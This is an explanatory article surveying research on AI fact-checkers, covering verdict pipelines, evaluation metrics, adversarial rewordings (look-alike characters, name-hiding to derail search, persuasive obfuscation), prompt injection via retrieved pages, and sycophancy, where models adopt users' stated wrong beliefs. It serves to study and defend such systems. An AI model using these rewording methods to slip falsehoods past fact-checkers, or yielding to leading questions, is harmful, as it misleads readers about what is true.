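# How AI fact-checkers can be manipulated by adversarial prompts and skewed by biased training data

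## How an AI fact-checker reaches a verdict

Fact-checking means testing a public claim against evidence and publishing a judgment on whether it is true. Journalists at organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact do this by hand, and a single check can take days. An AI fact-checker attempts the same job with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more. Somebody submits a claim, and the system looks for evidence and returns a verdict (a label such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence) with a justification, the written reasons for it.

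Some AI fact-checkers are pipelines that researchers built to check claims. Others are general chatbots that people use for this, often in public. On the social network X, users reply to a post, tag the platform's chatbot Grok and ask whether the post is true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) drew a 10% random sample of these requests from January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 requests, which suggests a total of nearly half a million over the two months.

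### One claim, step by step

*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how recent systems work through the example of a claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial.

The system first works out what would have to be true for the claim to hold and what information is missing. Here it has to establish whether the letter exists and who first reported it. Chatbot users choose the claim themselves, but in a newsroom, software first picks checkable statements out of speeches or social media feeds and, as the survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) describes, compares them with claims that fact-checkers have already dealt with.

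Next, the language model writes search queries, and a search tool returns very few documents. The system in *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) takes the top three pages for each web query. In laboratory tests, the search often runs over a fixed store of documents instead. Software turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and then picks the few documents nearest to the query. The other documents have no influence on the verdict.

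DEFAME's model then summarises each result, drops the irrelevant ones and reasons through the rest. In the Connery case, the decisive evidence is that the story began on Scoopertino, a satirical site that publishes invented news about Apple, so the verdict should be "refuted". If the evidence had been too thin, DEFAME would have planned new searches, for up to three rounds in all.

The justification comes last, as a short summary with links. Its fluency is a poor guide to its quality. Braun and colleagues asked people to rate reports on 36 claims, some written by DEFAME and some by OpenAI's GPT-4o without any search. The raters found the two about equally coherent, but rated DEFAME's reports higher on whether the evidence was enough to support the verdict.

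Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, compress the whole process into one line:

f(c, E(c)) = (y, j)

Here, c is the claim as worded, E(c) is the set of documents that the search returned for it, and f is the system that turns the claim and evidence into a verdict y and a justification j. Ou and colleagues set y = 0 for a true claim and y = 1 otherwise. Because the claim appears twice on the left-hand side, a change of wording can alter the verdict directly, by changing how the model handles the sentence, or indirectly, by changing which documents the search returns.

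Most real systems have more than two labels. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 real claims that many of the studies below use as a test, has four. It adds "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual three, to cover both sources that disagree and statements that are technically true but leave out important context.

### Four designs and where people use them

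The simplest design is a language model that answers only from what it learned in training, so E(c) is empty. A chatbot works this way whenever it replies without searching. This design is weaker on recent events. Braun and colleagues collected 300 claims from fact-checks published after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o alone got 35.2% of them right, while DEFAME, which uses the same model plus search, got 69.7%. On the older AVeriTeC claims the gap was much smaller, 62.1% against 70.5%, possibly because GPT-4o's training data included some of those claims or articles about them. Newer models have later cutoffs, but they have the same problem with events after those cutoffs.

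Most of the public now uses a model with web search, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode or Grok on X. These tools do well on easy material. *Althea* (2026) reports a comparison on ten claims, too few to rank the tools, in which ChatGPT running GPT-5 made no mistakes, Google AI Mode made one and Perplexity made two. Ou and colleagues point out that their own test model, a search-enabled GPT-4o that reached 90.5% before any attack, could often find a published fact-check of the same claim. When it did, its score measured the ability to look up somebody else's verdict, and a claim that appeared this morning has none. Users also can't always see what a verdict is based on. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers linked to a source or identified one by name. Another 59.8% referred to reports or searches without saying which, and the rest offered no evidence.

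An agent is a language model set up to plan its own next steps and call tools such as a search engine. InFact, which won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, splits the claim into sub-questions, answers them in turn and combines the answers. For the Connery claim, one sub-question is what kind of source first published the story, and answering it leads to Scoopertino. DEFAME, from the same group, plans some searches, looks at the results and plans again, rather than working through a fixed list of questions.

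So far these agents are used mainly in research and competitions, although newsrooms are among the intended customers. Upravitelev, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic Filtering Heuristics For Efficient Claim Verification*, designed theirs for speed because news agencies have limited money and computing power. Entrants in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition likewise had to finish each claim in under a minute, and could use only openly available models, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). Braun and colleagues wrote that their results did not yet justify real-world use.

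The oldest of the four designs is a classifier, a smaller model that engineers train on thousands of claims with their evidence and correct labels so that it can label new ones. The evidence usually comes from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but a fixed collection doesn't cover breaking news. They are still used in benchmark studies and as parts of larger pipelines, including AVeriTeC's baseline system. Much of the early research on attacks targeted classifiers, and its results may not apply to a chatbot with a search engine.

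### Measuring verdicts and attacks

Accuracy is the share of claims whose verdict matches the reference label, the answer the test's makers treat as correct. It overstates a system's ability when most claims have the same label. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62% of the claims are labeled "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 62%.

Macro F1 corrects for this. For each label, precision P is the share of claims given the label that should have it, and recall R is the share of claims that should have the label that are given it. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. This average can still hide large differences between labels. A baseline listed in *AMREx* (2024) had an F1 on AVeriTeC of 0.74 for refuted claims and 0.15 for conflicting evidence, and its macro F1 over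 all four labels was 0.49.

The counts in this table are invented. A tester gives a fact-checker 40 true and 60 false claims, then attacks the 80 it judged correctly.

| Claims | "Supported" | "Refuted" | "Not enough evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack: 40 true claims | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Before the attack: 60 false claims | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| After the attack: the 30 true claims it had right | 20 | 6 | 4 |
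| After the attack: the 50 false claims it had right | 18 | 24 | 8 |

Before the attack, the fact-checker labels 80 of the 100 claims correctly. Its F1 is 0.75 for "supported" and 0.83 for "refuted", so its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.79. A program that always prints "refuted" would have 60% accuracy on these claims but a macro F1 of only 0.38.

After the attack, the fact-checker rates 18 of the 50 false claims as true. This is an evasion rate of 36%, and each evasion presents a falsehood as verified. The fact-checker also now rates six of the 30 true claims as false, a sabotage rate of 20%, which discredits accurate reports.

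The attack success rate depends on how a study defines success. He and colleagues require a full reversal, from supported to refuted or vice versa, and test only claims that the system judged correctly before the attack. For DEFAME, this left 269 of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. Under their definition, the success rate in the table is 24 out of 80, or 30%. They also report a separate "system fail rate", which includes verdicts that changed to not enough evidence or conflicting evidence. Here that would be 36 out of 80, or 45%. Ou and colleagues count wrong verdicts, but only when the reworded claim passes checks that its meaning hasn't changed. Success rates from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the papers define success the same way.

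### The reference labels are human judgments

All these measures assume that the reference labels, which people wrote, are correct. For AVeriTeC, a paid annotator turned the reasoning in a published fact-check into questions and answers and proposed a verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the claim and those questions and answers, gave an independent verdict. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated the work, and if the verdicts still differed, the claim was discarded.

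Even after this filtering, when new annotators redid 100 claims, agreement on the verdict was κ = 0.619, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With four labels and the version of kappa that Schlichtkrull and colleagues used, this corresponds to the same label on about 71% of claims.

Professional fact-checkers' ratings appear to differ about as often. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared Snopes and PolitiFact ratings for 749 matched claims and found that 69.6% were identical. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, cite two earlier comparisons with similar results. Two American organisations agreed on 49 of 77 shared claims, and five Brazilian ones agreed on 97 of 142.

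But most of the disagreement in Lee and colleagues' data is fairly mild. Of the 228 mismatches, 98 came from the two organisations' different rating scales and 59 from a difference of emphasis. On a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise, Snopes chose False and PolitiFact chose Mostly False, because salaries had not risen but office budgets had. Another 57 pairs were similar claims, not identical ones. Lee and colleagues found one real contradiction in the whole set.

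If an attack flips a verdict from supported to refuted, the fact-checker has almost certainly failed, but a verdict that changes from refuted to "misleading" may be no further from the reference label than a second human's would be. In Altuncu and colleagues' collection of 113,762 distinct claims, an automatic matching procedure found only 2,977 that more than one organisation had checked, so most labels rest on a single organisation's judgment.

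People also choose the mix of claims in a test. Journalists pick claims that look dubious, which is why most claims in AVeriTeC are labelled refuted. Ordinary users ask about a different mix. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. A test made up mostly of false claims is a rather weak measure of how a system treats true ones, which are the targets of sabotage.

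### Where outsiders and bias get in

An outsider can influence the system at three points. Anyone can supply the claim c by submitting one or by writing a post that others will ask about. Anyone can add to the evidence E(c) by publishing a page that the search might return. The third point is the surrounding prompt, meaning all the other text that the model processes along with the claim. It has no symbol of its own in the formula and is part of f. The prompt includes the user's framing of the question, and it can also include prompt injection, which is text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Injected text may arrive inside a retrieved page, so the evidence and prompt routes overlap.

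The standard classification, from the survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, sorts 53 published attacks into three classes:

- Adversarial claim attacks, 38 of the 53, reword an existing claim or generate a new one that draws a wrong verdict.
- Adversarial evidence attacks, 13 of them, leave the claim alone and add or alter documents.
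- Adversarial claim-evidence pair attacks, the remaining two, create both together. The new evidence still supports or refutes the new claim, but the facts contradict those in the original pair, so a model that learned to go by wording gets caught out. They are closer to a stress test for trained classifiers than to anything a propagandist would do to a live chatbot.

The scheme has no class for the surrounding prompt, which reflects its origins in work on classifiers that took no instructions.

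Researchers disagree about how realistic evidence attacks are. Ou et al. consider them mostly impractical against systems that search the open web, because the attacker would need control over the sources. He et al. argue, in effect, that an attacker only needs to post content, since AVeriTeC's stored documents come from 397,491 web sources, including platforms where users write the content. The second argument seems stronger for live systems, though a planted page still has to appear among the few results the model processes.

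Bias can arise without an outside attacker. A classifier can learn an accidental pattern from its labelled data, such as an association between the words "did not" and refuted claims. The language model's general training can also introduce bias, because it shapes both the information the model retains and how it weighs a source. So can the operator's settings. DEFAME, for instance, blocked major fact-checking sites and limited searches to pages older than the claim. These restrictions are reasonable for a fair test, but they change what E(c) can contain. A company that runs a chatbot makes many such choices, including standing instructions that users may never see.

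The remaining errors are ordinary ones, with no attacker behind them and no consistent bias. Braun and colleagues examined 119 of DEFAME's mistakes and found that the most common was confusing neighbouring labels, such as refuted and misleading. Others came from evidence the search missed, reasoning errors such as mixed-up numbers, and premature verdicts. In several cases, DEFAME was right and the reference label was wrong. Experts' explanations can also be wrong. To illustrate retrieval, Liu and colleagues use the claim that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France, and explain that Tour First, an office block near Paris, is now taller. Tour First is about 100 metres shorter than the Eiffel Tower. The claim is false because other structures, such as the Millau Viaduct, are taller.

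Nobody can tell from a single wrong verdict whether manipulation, bias or ordinary error produced it. Telling these causes apart requires comparing verdicts on the same claim with and without the attack, or on many claims that differ only in who is speaking. It also requires repeating each test, because these systems give somewhat different answers each time. Over three runs on the recent claims, DEFAME's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points after a prompt change would be weak evidence that the change caused it.

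## Rewording a claim to change its verdict

An adversarial claim is a claim reworded to make an AI fact-checker return the wrong verdict, without changing the claim's factual content. The new wording can disrupt the search for evidence, the model's interpretation of it, or both.

### Typos, look-alike letters and synonyms

The early attacks were mostly simple edits aimed at classifiers. Liu and colleagues describe rules from 2019 that rephrased claims automatically, and short strings of words from 2020 that could flip a verdict when added to a claim. Other researchers targeted the search for evidence. One team replaced names with generic words, so that "Harvard University" became "university". Another rewrote claims in informal English, which reduced the share of the right documents found by a Wikipedia search tool from 90% to 72.2%.

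*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tested how language models handle 16 kinds of small edit to a claim. It used about 10,000 claims from FEVER, a large collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and left the evidence unchanged, so the edits could affect only how the models read the claims. The table shows results for Mistral 7B, a small open model, prompted with six worked examples. Random guessing among the three possible labels would score about 33%.

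| Edit to the claim | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.8% |
| Synonyms for adjectives | "good" becomes "nice" | 81.2% |
| Typo | "a innocent" becomes "ainnocent" | 78.2% |
| Look-alike characters, 25% setting | "n" becomes "ñ" | 76.2% |
| Look-alike characters, 50% setting | | 69.7% |
| Digits for letters (LEET), 25% setting | "Mexican" becomes "M3xican" | 51.7% |
| Digits for letters (LEET), 50% setting | | 43.0% |

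Swapping in synonyms had very little effect here. The accuracy of BERT, an older classifier, dropped from 94.0% to 81.4% after synonym swaps. But it dropped just as far when the only edit was changing "do not" to "don't", so the synonyms may not have been the cause.

Odd characters do more damage because a language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that occur often in its training data. A digit in the middle of a word splits a familiar token into rare pieces, and a small model may no longer recognise the word.

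Larger models can usually recover the original wording of a claim when its characters have been altered. Ou and colleagues tested letter swaps, look-alike characters, LEET and phonetic spellings on three fact-checkers that search the web, and the attack success rates ranged from 4.3% to 12.1%. One of the three, HiSS, gave no verdict on many of the LEET claims because it couldn't interpret them. Heavily distorted text is also hard for people to read, which makes it a poor way to spread a falsehood, and attackers now have better options.

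### Attacking the search and the reasoning

Ou and colleagues built DECEIVE-AFC to find fluent rewordings that work against systems with web search. It draws on three families of changes.

The first family targets the search. It replaces common words with rare ones, describes people instead of naming them, adds irrelevant background, or spreads the key words over several clauses. In an invented example, the claim about Sean Connery and the Apple commercial might be reworded to say that cinema's first James Bond turned down a computer maker's advertisement in writing. Most people could work out who is meant, but a search query built from that sentence contains neither "Connery" nor "Apple" and is less likely to lead to the satirical site where the story began.

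The second family of rewordings targets the model's reasoning. An attacker surrounds the claim with true but unrelated statements, nests it inside other clauses, phrases it as a condition or speculation, or uses double negatives. The fact-checker may still retrieve the right documents, but the model has more trouble connecting them to the claim.

The third family replaces a direct reference with a chain of indirect ones. If a claim identifies a person only by a film, and the film only by its director, the system has to identify the director, then the film, then the person before it can check the claim. A mistake at any step makes the later ones wrong too. This family overlaps with the first, which also removes names, but its aim is to add steps.

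The attacker in this study can submit claims and read the answers, but knows nothing about the system's internal workings or its sources. Ou and colleagues refined their wording on a substitute, a version of GPT-4o with web search, rather than on the systems they meant to attack. One copy of GPT-4o rewrote a claim, the substitute checked it, and another copy of GPT-4o compared the new verdict and justification with the old ones. A planning component then decided whether to stop, refine the wording or switch to another family of rewordings, for up to ten rounds. Extra rounds helped, but the gains shrank.

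A rewording counted only if it passed checks on its meaning. During the rewriting, software scored how similar the original and reworded claims were, and the score had to reach 0.85, where 1 means the same meaning. Each version also had to entail the other, so neither could be true without the other. The final evaluation lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that the two versions not contradict each other, but people reviewed every rewording that met only these looser standards.

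The test used 1,642 claims, 817 true and 825 false, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Rewording the claims lowered accuracy on the substitute system from 90.5% to 57.4%. Ou and colleagues then tested the reworded claims on three other fact-checkers, HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME. HiSS splits a claim into smaller ones and answers questions about each. LEMMA writes several search queries and adds the results to the model's reasoning. DEFAME plans its searches in rounds.

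| System | Original claims | Swapped letters | Look-alike characters | DECEIVE-AFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 70.1% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 53.7% |

LEMMA and DEFAME ended up barely above guessing. LEMMA was not very accurate before the attack, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Its published precision and recall imply that after the attack it gave the same label to nearly four-fifths of the claims. DEFAME's fall is more worrying, because it was the most accurate of the three and lost 25 points to wording that nobody had tuned against it. It still judged most of the claims it had previously got right correctly, so its verdicts did not become random, but a user has no easy way to tell which of them are still right.

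Users can learn little from the justifications about whether an attack has succeeded. Ou and colleagues found that the justifications stayed relevant to the claim and consistent with the wrong verdict. They changed more after a successful attack than after a failed one, scoring 0.47 and 0.62 respectively on a standard measure of word overlap between the old and new versions. Someone with both versions could notice that the new one relied on different evidence, but a user normally sees only one.

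These accuracy figures pool all three families, so they don't show how much of the loss came from failed searches and how much from failed reasoning. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) tests a similar attack on two academic systems and two real-world services. In this attack, two language-model agents rewrite claims to disrupt both search and reasoning.

### Persuasive wording

Propagandists use slogans, appeals to patriotism and vague language, which can also mislead a fact-checker. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite claims with 23 known persuasion techniques. They kept the 15 that usually didn't change whether a claim was true or false. They excluded appeals to fear, for example, because these turned most claims into statements that nobody could check.

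The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a similar collection with longer claims and evidence that includes tables. Leite and colleagues trained three models to label the claims true or false. One was RoBERTa, an older kind of classifier, and the other two were small language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model received either the claim alone or the claim with the correct evidence.

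They also compared two attackers. The random attacker picks a technique without knowing what works. The worst-case attacker tries all 15 versions of a claim and keeps the one that pushes the model furthest towards the wrong answer. RoBERTa's accuracy was as follows.

| Claims | Evidence supplied | No attack | Random attacker | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | None | 81.4% | 68.2% | 4.3% |
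| FEVER | Correct evidence | 94.3% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| FEVEROUS | None | 64.1% | 57.5% | 1.0% |
| FEVEROUS | Correct evidence | 89.4% | 72.6% | 25.0% |

The other two models did about as badly. RoBERTa lost only about three points on FEVER with evidence when the same rewriting model paraphrased the claims neutrally, so rewording alone doesn't explain the losses. Training on these particular collections doesn't explain them either, since a Llama model without that training fell from 89.3% to 77.1% under the random attacker and to 15.3% under the worst-case one.

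The most damaging technique was obfuscation, which means making a claim vague. In one FEVEROUS claim, the eggs of the Malaysian plover, a beach-nesting bird, are "incubated for 50 days". According to the evidence, incubation takes about 30 days, and the model correctly labelled the claim false. In the reworded version, "the species" incubates its eggs in coastal areas for "approximately one and a half months", and the model labelled that true.

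Vague wording makes a false claim harder to judge because the contradiction with the evidence is less obvious. "50 days" plainly contradicts "30 days", but a fact-checker has to convert "approximately one and a half months" into days and allow for "approximately" before comparing the two. When RoBERTa was given the correct evidence, this kind of obfuscation got 38% of false FEVER claims and 15% of false FEVEROUS claims past it. Attacking somebody's reputation or changing the subject got almost none past it.

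Vagueness hurts the search for evidence because it removes the specific words that lead to the right page. Replacing "Malaysian plover" with "the species", for example, removes a rare phrase and leaves one that could match many pages. Leite and colleagues tested the search step separately, using two tools to find the right Wikipedia pages. BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. Contriever compares embeddings, so it can match different words with similar meanings. Obfuscation cut recall, the share of the correct evidence that appeared among the first five results, by 53 percentage points for BM25 on FEVER and by 42 points for Contriever.

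Other techniques damaged mainly one stage. Repeating part of a claim got 25% of false FEVER claims past RoBERTa but cut BM25's recall by only 9 points, since all the original words remained. In a complete system, obfuscation would probably do more harm than either test shows, because the model would also have worse evidence.

### Why true claims were easier to discredit

The averages don't show how much the results differed between true and false claims. With correct evidence supplied, the random attacker got 7.0% of false FEVER claims accepted as true (evasion) and 39.2% of true ones rejected as false (sabotage). On FEVEROUS, the figures were 3.9% and 44.9%. Without evidence, however, evasion succeeded more often than sabotage on FEVER, at 30.6% compared with 21.7%.

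Leite and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the claim and the evidence. To accept a claim, a model has to find its content in the documents. Persuasive wording adds material that no encyclopedia contains, such as what "true fans" must recognise, and sometimes removes words that would have matched. This makes both true and false claims look unsupported, but for a false claim, "false" is the right answer. To get a false claim accepted, the attacker has to hide its contradiction with the evidence, and few techniques apart from obfuscation and repetition do that well.

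The choice of labels probably made the difference larger. These models could answer only true or false, so "false" was the only label that fit a claim that no longer matched its evidence. A fact-checker with a "not enough evidence" label might use it for many of these claims. That would still be a failure, since an accurate report would go unconfirmed, but it would be less harmful than calling the report false.

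### What the worst-case attacker needs

The near-zero accuracies in the worst-case column need careful interpretation because they assume an attacker who can submit up to 15 versions of every claim and see the probability that the model gives to each label. Public chatbots generally return text, not probabilities, and their answers vary from one run to the next. An attacker could practise on a substitute model, as Ou and colleagues did, but Leite and colleagues didn't test whether the worst version for one model is also the worst for another.

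Much of this attacker's power comes simply from having many tries. If each version of a claim has a chance p of fooling the model, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k versions works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For false FEVER claims with evidence, p averaged 0.07 and k was 15, so the formula gives 66%, while the measured rate was 75.9%. For FEVEROUS, p was 0.039, so the formula gives 45%, and the measured rate was 43.4%. The worst-case results therefore add less than they seem to, because they are roughly what we would expect when somebody keeps trying against a model that fails 4% to 7% of the time. A patient propagandist who can test posts before publishing them is a realistic threat, but a person who gets a single attempt is much less of one.

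The choice of models and text also limits the results. The rewriting model and the two language models it attacked had only seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and are far weaker than current chatbots. Leite and colleagues chose them partly so that others could repeat the work. A stronger checker would probably resist more of these rewordings, though a stronger rewriting model might also produce better ones. The claims and evidence came from Wikipedia, which is tidier than news stories or social media posts.

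### When a reworded claim is no longer the same claim

If a rewording changes what a claim says, a changed verdict may be correct. The plover example is a borderline case. The rewording replaces "50 days" with the vaguer "approximately one and a half months", which would also fit an incubation of 44 days, and it drops the bird's name. With the plover evidence attached, a careful reader can still tell which species the claim means and that it is false, because 30 days is not close to a month and a half. A fact-checker that received only the sentence couldn't know which bird to look up, so "not enough evidence" would be the right verdict. Some of the measured damage to search therefore comes from rewordings that removed the claim's subject.

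In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this problem inflates attack results. They had GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B each rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five styles, which gave 4,000 rewordings. Their software then split every claim into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as a date or a "not". A rewording could add material, but it passed only if every statement in the original could still be recovered from it.

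One of the claims says that the 2007 film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. Mistral's rewording gave the year as 2007 and added a rumour about 2005. The fact-checker no longer labelled the claim false, so the attack would usually be counted as a success, even though the rewording had corrected the error it was supposed to keep. GPT-4.1's rewording kept 2010 and still avoided a "false" verdict, which is a real evasion.

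Many rewordings that appeared to succeed had changed the claim itself. The most extreme were Mistral's rewordings that left out details. Against a fact-checker built on Gemma 7B, another small model, they succeeded on 78.4% of the claims by the usual count, but only one of the 375 claims (0.27%) was reworded successfully with its meaning intact. Filtering by similarity score removed few of these false successes. GPT-4.1's rewordings in the same style succeeded on 41.1% of the claims before filtering, 40.3% after a similarity filter with a threshold of 0.65, and only 2.1% after the full check.

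Some rewordings fooled the fact-checkers without changing the claim. When GPT-4.1 made claims more complex, 57.1% of its rewordings fooled a BERT classifier, and 51.7% did so with the original claim intact. Against the Gemma fact-checker, those figures were 8.0% and 7.5%. Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 restore the missing facts in 40 rewordings that had fooled the fact-checker but left out part of the original claim. Only nine still fooled it after the repair. Their software agreed with human judgments on only 87.5% of a sample of 400.

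Ou and colleagues' results look fairly well protected against this criticism, since people reviewed the doubtful cases. The final automatic check alone would not have been enough, because a vaguer claim doesn't contradict a precise one. When they switched off the meaning check during rewriting, the share of changed verdicts rose slightly, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but the share that passed the final evaluation fell from 36.6% to 23.1%, so almost half of the changed verdicts no longer counted.

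The persuasion study is more exposed to this problem. Its annotators checked a random sample of 690 rewordings, 30 for each of the 23 techniques. Among the 15 techniques that Leite and colleagues kept, 90.2% of the sampled rewordings had the same truth label as the original, 8.2% had become impossible to verify from the evidence, and 1.6% had switched from true to false or the reverse. Those error rates are tolerable for the random attacker. But the worst-case attacker picks from 15 versions of each claim, and if about 10% of versions are faulty, the formula above implies that nearly 80% of claims have at least one faulty version. A faulty version is also more likely than a sound one to draw a verdict that is scored as wrong. Since the annotators didn't specifically check the versions this attacker chose, the true worst-case accuracy could be much higher than the table suggests.

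Human reviewers can't always settle whether a rewording keeps a claim's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four researchers judged this for rewordings of 282 scientific claims. They accepted 81.8% of the rewordings but often disagreed about which ones to reject. Their agreement corrected for chance (κ) was only 0.25, partly because most answers were "yes", and a measure that allows for this gave 0.71.

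### Tests on newer models

Wu and colleagues mainly studied whether everyday rewriting by a language model changes verdicts. They tested 11 open models, including two versions of Google's Gemma 4, on claims from scientific papers. Each claim came with a table or figure that supported it and an altered version that refuted it. Correcting grammar, improving the flow or adopting an academic style rarely changed accuracy significantly.

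Cautious wording had a small but consistent effect. Wu and colleagues had each model judge every claim ten times and counted how often it answered "supported". When they rewrote claims in a more cautious tone, such as by changing "13%" to "roughly 13%", all 11 models answered "supported" more often for claims that the evidence refuted, by 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word raised the rate by 1.4 to 3.7 points. Few verdicts changed, because the models usually gave the same answer in nearly all ten runs. Some of this shift is reasonable, since a vaguer claim is harder to refute. But the shift remained after Wu and colleagues removed the rewordings that had hedged a number or a comparison, so the models seem to respond to the tone as well.

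Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested GPT-5.4 Pro, a much stronger model, on real claims that contain numbers and supplied the correct evidence. Changes that kept a number's value made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 Pro judged 78.1% of the original true claims correctly, compared with 81.4% when they switched numbers between digits and words, 77.0% when they added "about", and 82.4% when they replaced a number with a range that contained it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost at most four points. On false claims, GPT-5.4 Pro stayed above 92% however they changed the numbers.

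Even without an attack, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected about 22% of the true claims but accepted only about 5% of the false ones. This far more capable model has the same lean towards "false" that made sabotage easy in the persuasion study.

Edits that changed the meaning caused more trouble. When Aarnes and Setty replaced the numbers in true claims with rows of # symbols, GPT-5.4 Pro gave the expected answer, "false", only 17% of the time. This was partly because a claim with a blank in it is incomplete rather than false, and the model had no label for incomplete claims. It caught 39% of the claims in which they had negated the value, although there were only 52 of those. When they changed a value and also switched it between digits and words, the model accepted about 14% of the false claims. These results suggest that the model sometimes relies on the general resemblance between claim and evidence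 without comparing the figures, although the claims aren't strictly adversarial, since the facts changed.

So ordinary rewording seems unlikely to change recent models' verdicts when they are given the right documents. But neither of these 2026 tests made the model search for its own evidence or tried to find the most damaging wording, the two things that made DECEIVE-AFC effective. A stronger model may write better search queries for a claim that hides names, but if the search still misses the right page, better reasoning about the wrong pages will be of limited help.

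## Leading questions, hidden instructions and operator settings

A verdict can also change while the claim's wording stays the same. The cause can be how the user phrases the question, what outsiders hide in the retrieved pages, or the rules set by the operator, which is the company or group that runs the system.

### One claim in three settings

An invented example is the claim that the town council of Norvale cut its library budget by 30% last year. The council's published accounts show a cut of 12%, but a local campaigner's blog gives the figure as 30%.

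One user asks whether the claim is true. The system searches for Norvale's library budget, finds the accounts and the blog, gives more weight to the accounts and returns "refuted".

Another user asks why the council hid its 30% cut. This wording changes the first step, in which the system works out what it has to establish. The system now has to explain a cover-up, and the size of the cut looks settled. The search queries probably contain words such as "hid", which match the blog better than the accounts. The system may repeat the 30% figure without giving a verdict on it.

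Now suppose the operator has told the system to disregard whatever public bodies publish about themselves. The neutral question leads to the same search as before, but the system discards the accounts before weighing the evidence. Only the blog is left, so the verdict becomes "supported". This rule affects every user who asks about a public body, whereas the leading question affected only one person's answer.

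### Opinions and assumptions in the question

Even one sentence of framing can change a verdict. In a bachelor's thesis, *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Serafeimidi (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 350 claims about numbers along with the evidence from PolitiFact's articles. Some prompts added that the claim "is considered" true, false or conflicting. When the added label was a wrong "false", the model repeated it for 47–73% of claims under most of the eight prompt styles. It usually repeated a wrong "true" for only 8–24%. The model made errors on 31–45% of the claims without any hint, so the hint didn't cause all of these mistakes. Another language model rated how well the justifications matched the evidence, and the hints hardly changed its ratings, so the justifications gave little sign of a problem.

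Researchers call this tendency to adapt answers to the user's views sycophancy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested which ways of stating an opinion have the most effect. They gave 14 open models about 42,600 short-answer factual questions and no search tool. Average accuracy was about 57% with no opinion in the prompt. It fell to 28% when the user presented a wrong answer as something "we" think and asked what "we" think the answer is. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Whether users called themselves experts or novices changed accuracy by at most two points.

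The result for "we" may exaggerate the problem, because a model asked what "we" think could reasonably repeat the answer "we" have just given. But every model did worse when given wrong opinions than when given none, and the larger models were only somewhat more resistant.

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to real fact-checking. They told three Chinese models to act as fact-checking assistants and answer 12,165 questions from real searches with yes, no or uncertain, working from memory. The table shows the results when the user stated a wrong belief and the models' step-by-step reasoning was switched on.

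| Model | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 61.3% → 56.1% | 29.3% → 41.4% | 9.5% → 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.7% → 54.8% | 19.9% → 26.9% | 23.3% → 18.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 62.8% → 63.0% | 21.1% → 31.1% | 16.1% → 5.9% |

Most of the damage doesn't show up in accuracy scores. Doubao's accuracy didn't fall, but its share of wrong answers rose by ten points because the user's belief led it to give definite wrong answers where it had previously answered "uncertain". With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek changed 18.4% of its originally correct answers to "uncertain", which avoids endorsing a falsehood but leaves the user without a correction.

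A loaded question can have a larger effect because it assumes a claim is true instead of asking whether it is. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested GPT-4o on the positions that German parties had declared on 38 policies before the 2024 European election. GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time when asked directly whether a party held a position. The loaded questions assumed a false position, for example by asking whether voters had discovered that a party wanted to abandon the euro, which it didn't. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 38.1% of its answers, went along with it in 41.4%, and was unclear in the rest.

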